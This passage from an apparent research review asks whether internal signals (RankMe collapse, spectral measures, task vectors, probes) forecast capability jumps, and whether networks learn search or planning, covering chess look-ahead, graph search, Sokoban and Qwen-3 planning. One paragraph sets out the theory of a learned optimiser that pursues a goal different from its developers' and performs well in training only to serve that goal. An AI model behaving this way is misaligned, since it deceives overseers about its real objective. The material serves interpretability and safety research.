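| Multiplying a two-digit number by a one-digit number | 3,500 |
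| Multiplying two two-digit numbers | 43,000 |

An alarm that went off at step 1,000 of every run, without measuring anything, would also have gone off before each hard task at the middle level was learned. The perfect record therefore follows almost automatically from defining a hard task as one that takes thousands of steps to learn. The depth of the collapse separated hard tasks from easy ones, but it predicted the order in which the hard tasks were learned no better than chance.

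We also can't tell from these runs whether the collapse distinguishes models that will learn a task from models that won't, because models learned the task in 142 of the 144 cases. One of the two exceptions was a run that Billa stopped early. In the other, the smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, although its activations for multiplication collapsed as usual. This was a false alarm, but one case isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

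Billa's results from Pythia suggest the same thing. After screening seven additional benchmarks for a suitably hard task, Billa chose a test of logical deduction. The model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe had reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as a warning about 49,000 steps ahead. But RankMe collapsed similarly at the same step in the model with 410 million parameters, whose accuracy peaked at 28% before falling to 4%. At step 1,000, the signal would have looked much the same in both models, though the larger one finished training with far higher accuracy.

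The apparent lead also depends on how one measures success. Billa also tried using the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, dating learning to the point halfway between its starting and final values. By this measure, the collapse came before learning in only 22% of hard cases in the 85-million-parameter model. Accuracy at that point was still between 0% and 15%, so Billa argues that the model hadn't really learned the task. But log-probability is also a behavioural measure, and it moved 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy. A forecaster could watch it rise, but couldn't use the halfway point as an alarm, because that point depends on the final value.

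Billa also trained linear probes, which could often extract the correct token before the model passed the 50% mark. The probes' lead may come partly from scoring them on individual tokens and the model on whole answers. Just before the smallest model learned two-digit addition, the probe got 75% of tokens right, and the model got 43% of answers right. If an answer has three tokens and the errors are independent, 75% accuracy per token gives 42% accuracy on whole answers.

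To test whether the collapse contributes to learning, Billa froze one of two layers of the smallest model during the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the other layer brought it forward by 8,000. With a different random seed, freezing either layer caused a delay. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable evidence about cause.

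RankMe may still reflect a real property of a model's solution. For remainders, it fell to about 2 at every model size, which fits the idea that models represent remainders as positions on a circle, since a circle needs two dimensions. If researchers confirmed this, they could use RankMe to learn something about the solution a model is forming, but not to predict when the model will be able to use it.

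### Spectral warnings and the need for negative runs

RankMe belongs to a wider family of spectral measures, which summarise the strengths of the directions in a matrix computed from a network. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proposed spectral early warnings and studied them in four settings where networks change abruptly. One of their measures is based on heat capacity, which can change sharply when a material melts or boils. According to Howe, the paper doesn't report lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler measures. Without those results, a forecaster can't tell how far to trust the warnings.

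Howe's results show that an initial success can mislead. Besides the language models, Howe studied 466 grokking runs, some trained on remainder arithmetic and others on images of handwritten digits. A spectral signal that required no knowledge of the correct answers appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, far more than any other signal in these runs. Howe then held the method fixed and tested it on new runs, where it raised false alarms in runs that never generalised.

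The reason was that in many of the original runs, Howe had changed the training procedure to make generalisation come earlier or later. The signal largely reflected those changes. It did correlate with when the network generalised, but it would have been useless in a run without the same changes.

A mechanistic signal can also mislead, as it did with the trap language. But Howe knew what a previous-token head does, and so could predict the conditions in which one would form without induction. With the spectral signal, Howe discovered the problem only after the alarm had failed. An unexplained statistic therefore needs testing on a wider range of negative runs, because the forecaster has little idea where to look for exceptions.

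### Predicting one task from others

Some internal signals fall between these two kinds. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used task vectors, which summarise a model's activations while it performs a task. To make one, they gave the model many examples of the task, kept only those it answered correctly, and averaged its activations just before it answered. The vector reflects the computation the model uses, but researchers can make it without knowing what that computation is.

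They studied 91 tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were simple, such as making a noun plural or putting a word in capitals. Others combined these operations, so that "child" becomes "CHILDREN". To predict a model's learning curve on a combined task, they took a weighted combination of its curves on other tasks:

predicted accuracy at step t = Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ(t)

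Here aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on task i at step t, and the weight wᵢ depends on how similar the task vectors are. The predicted and actual curves were often similar in shape, with an average squared correlation of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points.

The squared correlation can make a prediction look better than it is, because it doesn't measure whether the whole curve is too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's performance, the squared correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error more than doubled, from 10 points to 24. Across all the models, predictions from simple tasks alone were off by 19 to 32 points. A forecaster would often be in this position, with results on the component skills but none on similar combinations.

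The formula also can't predict a jump in advance unless someone first forecasts the scores on the other tasks. Its weights are the same at every step, so predicting accuracy after 500 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores after 500 billion tokens. It can estimate the result of a test that nobody ran on an existing model, which could save effort in monitoring.

Two choices in the method further limit what it can show about new capabilities. The vectors use only correct answers, so a task the model can't do at all has no vector. Liu and colleagues also discarded tasks whose scores barely changed during training. Most of these involved reversing a word, and accuracy on them usually stayed at zero. Including them would have tested whether the method could predict a lack of improvement.

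The behavioural half of the study may be more useful for forecasting. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its component tasks. A developer could use this order to anticipate which skill a new model will acquire next, without examining its internals. The order was much less consistent when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy. Like other forecasts from past models, a forecast based on this order covers only tasks that earlier models have learned.

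### What understanding adds

Together, these studies suggest that understanding a mechanism helps most in deciding which signal to watch and when to stop trusting it. A developer who knew nothing about the induction circuit could measure thousands of internal quantities and would find many that change before the jump. Some would do so by coincidence, and others, like Billa's collapse, because they change early in every run. Knowing that induction heads depend on a previous-token head let Howe choose a single signal in advance and test it on new runs.

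Howe's grokking experiments offer some evidence on the second decision. On networks that classify digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. One of its signals was the overall size of the weights, which usually falls before such a network generalises. When Howe held the weights at a fixed size during training, the forecaster stopped giving useful warnings. The change disrupted the same signals that had prevented false alarms in ordinary runs.

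Howe replaced the fitted rule with one based on earlier research into why the size of the weights matters. The new rule checked whether the weights were within a range that allows generalisation and whether the network had begun to represent the right content. It gave 12,400 steps of warning even in the altered runs. This supports the view that mechanistic knowledge helps a forecast keep working when training changes, but the evidence is limited because the range came from Howe's own earlier work on closely related networks.

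However, thresholds fitted to the arithmetic networks failed on the digit classifiers, and vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no forecaster that kept false alarms at or below 5%. Some networks in that set formed much of the structure needed to generalise but never generalised, and they showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before their jumps. Detecting part of a solution is therefore not enough to forecast a jump without knowing what else the network needs.

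Mechanistic understanding can also be wrong in detail. Howe knew the induction circuit well but wrongly expected previous-token heads to form in text without repetition, and could only discover the error by running the experiment. A mechanistic explanation gives a forecaster better hypotheses about when an alarm will fail, but the forecaster still has to test them on negative runs.

An unexplained statistic could still be a reliable basis for forecasts if it passed tests as demanding as those Howe set for the previous-token head. RankMe hasn't yet been tested on enough negative cases, and Howe's spectral signal failed when it was. But Howe acknowledges that most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor, so the mechanistic alternative isn't available for them either.

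## What is learned search, and how is it recognised inside a network?

Howe could set an alarm for induction because researchers had already described the circuit behind it. Learned search would matter much more to developers, but its mechanism is less well understood. To watch for it, a forecaster first has to decide what would count as search.

### The parts of a search

A network searches if it generates several possible courses of action, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses one by comparing the predicted results. Hubinger and colleagues add that the standard used for the comparison must be explicitly represented inside the system. The search is learned if training produced it without anyone programming it.

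Two simpler computations can lead to the same choice as search. One is look-ahead along a single line. A chess network might represent a promising knight move, the opponent's reply and its own next move, then use the result to decide whether to play the knight move, without examining any alternative. The other is a set of heuristics, rules that apply directly to the current situation. A network could give a high score to any knight move that attacks two pieces at once, without representing any later position.

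Good results alone therefore can't show that a network is searching. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, for example.

Search can also happen outside the network's internal computation. Most strong chess engines run a search program written by engineers, which uses a neural network to evaluate each position. A language model can write out a search as text that anyone can read. Looking inside the network is most useful when the search happens within a single pass, because the output then shows only the final choice.

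### Why search could bend a trend

The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues showed how a switch from directly tuned responses to search could bend a performance curve. A real network's success would then depend more on how many alternatives and future steps it can examine, so its scores on unfamiliar problems could begin to rise with the computation available for each problem.

Search written out as text provides some evidence of this effect. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares language models that give a path through a maze directly with models trained to write out a search first. On small mazes, the direct models did about as well as smaller models that searched. The gap between the two approaches widened as the mazes grew, but a forecaster who tested only small mazes would have seen little sign of this. Because the researchers taught the models to search, we can't tell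 from this result when a network would learn to search by itself.

Hubinger and colleagues treat learned search mainly as a safety concern. Developers might unintentionally train a network that searches powerfully, and it might take extreme actions to score well by its own standard. That standard might also differ from the developers' goal. For example, a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red objects, and both would succeed in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that searches for red objects would navigate skilfully to the furniture. In the worst case they consider, a network whose objective differs from the developers' performs well in training only because doing so serves its own objective.

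Their paper is theoretical, and they did not think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous searches of this kind. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was searching, because search had no precise general definition and researchers could not interpret networks well enough.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied such a network. They took it from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search program. Without the search program, the network still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Other researchers have looked for planning in language models and in agents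 that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each square. Its training also favours look-ahead, because it learned to reproduce the results of searches run by an earlier version of the engine.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 before it outputs the knight move.

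They first used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations at one square from the altered board into the run on the original board, and measured how much this changed the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

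Patching the destination of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the first move's destination and the altered square, which should matter anyway.

One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination, where the network uses it to choose a move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight that connects these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

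Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so a knight head attends to squares a knight's move away. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't yet reached.

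Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's destination from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The patching and blocking experiments show that the network also uses this information.

The puzzles may make look-ahead seem more common than it is. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before the researchers filtered the puzzles, the figure was 47%. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply went to a different square. In those puzzles, the researchers also found no similar role for the square of the reply, although a move-by-move simulation would have to include that reply. They suggest that the reply may usually be obvious.

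Jenner and colleagues claim to have found look-ahead, and they say explicitly that they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Their experiments therefore support one part of the definition of search, that the network predicts what a move leads to, but they do not show whether it does this for several candidate moves.

### Does the network compare alternatives?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network.

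The mechanism also depended on the pattern of moves. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The same head responded to similar patterns later in a line, carrying information back from the fifth move as well as the third. This suggests that the network can reuse the mechanism at different distances, which a search would need. But a head that responds to certain patterns could also be part of a sophisticated set of heuristics, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network uses search or heuristics.

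To look for signs that the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if the network examined both lines. But it doesn't show that the network compares them internally, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so a patch that weakens one of two leading moves automatically makes the other more likely.

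In a network like this, the output layer scores every legal move and turns the scores into probabilities, so it always makes some comparison between moves, even if heuristics supply all the scores. A more informative test is whether the network predicts the consequences of several moves before scoring them. Cruz's result is some evidence that it does this for two moves.

A newer Leela network called BT4 also seems to process rival moves separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke its computation into simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two leading moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features across both sets. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was below 2%. This separation is consistent with a search that evaluates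 several moves in parallel. But many of the features describe attacks and defences on the current board, so the separate pathways could also be separate sets of heuristics.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows that the network doesn't search reliably even one move deep. White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they suppressed a feature that detects one of White's pawns, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. A search that checked the result of each legal move would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

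### Small transformers that search graphs

Researchers can identify search more completely in a simpler task. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way connections. Each transformer also received a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path between them. Many logic problems have this form, because a chain of statements such as "if A then B" forms a path.

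Whether the network learned to search depended on its training data. Ordinary random graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which all distances were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer network trained on these solved new graphs almost perfectly. Another, trained on distances of up to 12 steps, also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but not at longer distances.

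The researchers worked out the method by tracing which attention operations affected the answer. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. Suppose a path runs from A through B, C and D to E. If the network has stored that A leads to C and C leads to E, merging the sets for A and C adds E to the set for A. The distance covered can double with each merge, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

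This is close to a full search. The possible moves are the points next to the start, the stored sets show where they lead, and the network can choose one that leads to the goal. Because the network processes all the points at once, a researcher looking only for one that tries paths one after another could miss the search. The tracing method found these merges in almost all the examples it examined in trained networks, but not in an untrained one. It also helped explain why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed beyond 14. The network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because its training never required it to cover the greatest possible distance.

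Knowing the algorithm makes it possible to calculate how far deeper networks could search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that, on the related task of deciding which points are connected, a network with L layers can handle graphs whose most distant points are up to 3^L steps apart. That is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network that writes its search out as it goes and can look ahead

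1 + 2^(k−3)

steps with k layers. This gives 9 steps for six layers, 33 for eight and 129 for ten. A forecaster who found such an algorithm in a small network would have a reason to expect much faster improvement with depth than a curve fitted to heuristics would suggest.

These formulas describe what a network could do, but training may not produce a network that does it. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on larger and larger graphs, with 14 seeds at each graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with more parameters reached a partial solution sooner, but the number of parameters had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the full one. Letting the networks write out their search steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled with larger graphs.

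Saparov and colleagues take this as evidence that larger transformers will not learn to search robustly through standard training. Their networks were tiny, though, and they accept that search might emerge in much larger ones. Training methods could also change. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a simple task in which several chains lead from the start and only one ends at the goal. Standard language models trained in the usual way fail at it, but a transformer of a different design could solve small versions. A developer might therefore get search by changing the data or the architecture, even at a size where all earlier networks lacked it.

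### Correct solutions that the network overrides

A network can also look ahead successfully and still give the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They read out the move the network would have chosen at each layer by switching off the contributions of later layers. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't.

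They found 8,648 of them using filters like those in the earlier study, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles. They excluded lines the network couldn't follow by requiring it to give every later winning move a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played.

They then repeated the earlier tests, and look-ahead appeared to work normally. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. Removing the same attention weight again lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

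The late layers seem to override the solution because they favour safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Across ordinary positions, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's activations. They used positions from general play to calculate a pattern that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, then added it just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed on 129 that it had got right. Random patterns helped much less.

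Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set for which no layer had found the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which chess puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering a solution the network had already found. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but 71.7% may overstate how often steering recovered such a solution.

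The training objective doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, it placed an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The last layer also usually helps. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1,670. Caution seems to work well in most games but fail in these unusual positions.

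Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network has the corresponding ability. On the forgotten puzzles, a forecaster who relied on evidence of look-ahead would have expected the network to play the winning move, and would have been wrong every time. The forecaster would also have needed to know how the last layers use the result of the look-ahead.

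## Does learned search show inside a model before it shows in behaviour?

The chess and graph experiments were mostly done on networks that had finished training, so they don't show whether look-ahead or search forms before the behaviour it supports. One group of researchers checked which came first as an agent learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Others compared language models of different sizes, looking for a simpler kind of planning than search.

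### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. Nobody gave it a search program or a model of how the game works.

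The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly. It has three layers, and each updates its state three times before every move. Each layer's state has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square, so researchers can look up what the network stores about a particular square.

Agents of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few moves, which gives them extra updates before they act. This suggests planning, but heuristics that take several updates to settle could produce the same improvement. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

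Researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the agent's activations, the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the raw board, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

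These decoded plans changed while the agent was thinking. In one level, the plan was first to push a box through a short corridor, then to push it along a longer route that the agent could complete. In another, the plan was to push two boxes to the same target until one was reassigned to a different target. Bush and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, but they also tested the agent more systematically on levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra thinking steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra steps to do as well, as one would expect if it searches back from the far end.

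Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on its plans, using 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns. A similar intervention on a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

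### When the plans appear in training

To see how these plans develop, Bush and colleagues then saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of a 250-million-move run. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and measured how accurately the probes decoded the agent's plans. They also gave the agent 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many more it solved with five extra thinking steps than without them.

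The checkpoints with the clearest plans gained the most from extra steps, and this was true for all three layers. Early in training, the agent became able to improve its decoded plan during the extra steps, at about the same point as it became able to solve more levels with them.

This is evidence that the plans support the behaviour, but it doesn't show which came first. Bush and colleagues plotted one measure against the other, so their comparison doesn't show how many moves separated the two. They conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only once its plans are well enough formed. That is consistent with the plans forming shortly before the behaviour appeared, but doesn't establish it. The checkpoints were a million moves apart, too far to measure a shorter lead.

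The internal measure also depends on behaviour. The probes learn to predict what the agent will do, so they can't score well if it wanders unpredictably, even if parts of the planning mechanism already exist in its weights. For a forecaster, the test with extra thinking time is a strong alternative, because it requires only the ability to make the agent wait. In this run, it would have revealed planning at about the same time as the probes.

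The weights might give an earlier signal. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a Sokoban network of the same design builds its plans. Its three layers hold 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of them store parts of routes. For example, a high value in one means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% when the researchers did the same to the other 37.

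Suppose a box is to the left of its target, with a clear path between them. The network first marks "right" near the box and near the target. Certain weights then copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two segments meet. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights carry these values back along a blocked route, which erases it. If two good routes remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

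This mechanism helps explain why extra time is useful, since every update lets the routes grow. The researchers also used it to get a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, by making the copying weights 1.4 times as strong.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. The network generates routes, rejects those that fail and chooses among the rest, but its standard for choosing is less clear. Training penalised the agent for every move, yet the stored values don't reflect route length, and the network tends to choose short routes because they join up sooner. Someone who applies Hubinger and colleagues' definition strictly could therefore doubt that the network explicitly represents its standard.

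The copying weights have a recognisable pattern, which the researchers also found in four networks trained from other seeds. Someone could look for this pattern at every checkpoint of a new run, even while the agent still played badly. But as with remainder addition, they would know what to look for only because someone had already analysed a finished network.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

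A language model might also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this in the open Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". By their definition, the model plans if an internal representation of "accountant" causes it both to choose "an" and to write "accountant".

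The second condition rules out many cases in which a model only represents a later word in advance. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Even a model that meets both conditions may not be searching, because neither condition requires it to compare "accountant" with any other word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only 105 require "an", so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored the two articles separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the models got more of the "an" cases right as size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of them right.

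Hanna and Ameisen studied how the models did this using transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's computation into many features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each easier to interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the model became less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct. The effect was much weaker when they let those features act only directly on the output, so the intermediate features contribute to it.

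The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had planning features, even though they often failed. Where they had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely. Doing the same to random features didn't help. The smaller models thus contained working parts of the mechanism, but the activity of these parts was too weak.

Behaviour was already improving at those sizes, so this was not an early warning of what the larger model would do. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each had far fewer planning features active on the "an" cases they got wrong than on those they got right. The two smallest models, which never chose "an", seldom had any active, so a developer who had trained only those two would have seen little sign of the skill in their internals or their behaviour.

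Amplifying features seems to have helped even the smallest models, where they had features to amplify, and this is the closest thing to evidence of an internal sign that appears before the behaviour. However, Hanna and Ameisen chose which features to amplify by looking for the word they knew the model should write. They also scored behaviour only by the article that each model ranked first. The probability of "an" might have been rising in the small models before it overtook "a", and a fair test would have to show that internal features predict the change better than this probability does.

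In a second task, the models had to complete sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". When one animal was left, the two smallest models failed to choose "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model was always right. But the small models could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, writing "there are 1 dog". A feature for "1" could therefore easily mislead, because it could be active in a model that had worked out the answer but couldn't yet use it to choose the verb.

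Performance depended on training and the task as well as size. Versions of the models without the final training on instructions did slightly better at choosing "an" but never became reliable at choosing "is". In a Spanish version of the task, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the feminine nouns right, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features. They conclude that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. A warning sign that works for English articles might therefore be of little use for detecting planning in general.

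Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning may come late. In ordinary training, a model always continues from the correct text, so it is given the right article even when it would have chosen the wrong one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, might put more pressure on it to plan. They haven't tested this, although the Sokoban agent did learn to plan when trained this way.

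### Rhyming with and without a plan

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. The best-known evidence of longer planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave this model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model reached that word. Intervening on such features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

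Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme, and about 80% when matching vowels also counted. But it mostly did so without planning the line. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the end of a line of verse directed attention back to the last word of the first line, and the model took the rhyme sound from that word.

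To check for planning, the researchers replaced the features for the original rhyme with those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features control the final word. The words before it also changed, but they didn't help set up the new rhyme. With the new features in place, a model was just as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

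There were some signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a feature for "night" that sometimes led the model to write the whole phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in ordinary prose, larger models were more likely to adapt the preceding words, but even the 14-billion-parameter model produced a coherent, adapted phrase only about 10% of the time. A forecaster who expected rhyming to depend on the kind of planning seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have found little of it in Qwen-3 and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't rhyme.

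*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines the line break in a rhyming couplet, where earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found signs of planning. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained two probes to predict the rhyming word the model would go on to write, one from the activations at the line break and the other from the activations at the first token of the second line. If a model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, the line-break probe should do better.

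The line break's accuracy advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones. Probes on general text predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the result reflects something specific to rhyming.

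Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they copied the activations at one position from a line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activations from every layer:

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
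|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model used what it had stored at the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, attention heads moved the information to the line break, and in later layers the rhyme depended on that position. Patching five heads along this path had about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between this model and the others is too large to be explained by the small sample, and a second method with far more prompts gave the same result.

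### Why the probe alone would have raised false alarms

Suppose a forecaster had treated a clear probe advantage at the line break as a sign that a model plans there or soon will. They would have flagged the largest model in each family, but only Gemma-3 used the information. Larger Qwen or Llama models might eventually use it too, in which case the forecaster was early, but none of the models Ma and Rui tested provides evidence for that.

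Within the Gemma family, the alarm would have been right eventually but poorly timed. The advantage was already clear at 1 billion parameters, but the information had almost no effect until somewhere between 12 and 27 billion. The probe results rose steadily through this range and did not show the size at which the model began to use the information.

The false alarms arise because a probe detects a copy of the rhyme word's sound at the line break whether or not the model uses it. A line break can pick up this sound by attending to the word before it. Later tokens can still attend to the rhyme word itself, so the model can rhyme without using the copy.

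Hanna and Ameisen found the same problem in a different task. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. For some models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four animals the model would introduce. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from another prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

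### Which came first

The order of events differs from case to case:

| Case | Inside the model | In behaviour | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent during training | Decoded plans become clearer | Agent gains more from time to think | Together, as far as the checkpoints show |
| Qwen-3 choosing "an" | Planning features common from 4 billion parameters | Partial success from 4 billion | Together, with a possible faint lead in smaller models |
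| Qwen-3 completing couplets | Little planning of the line | Frequent rhymes in larger models | Behaviour without the internal sign |
| Largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models at the line break | Rhyme readable but unused | Rhyme depends on the earlier word | Internal sign without the expected planning |
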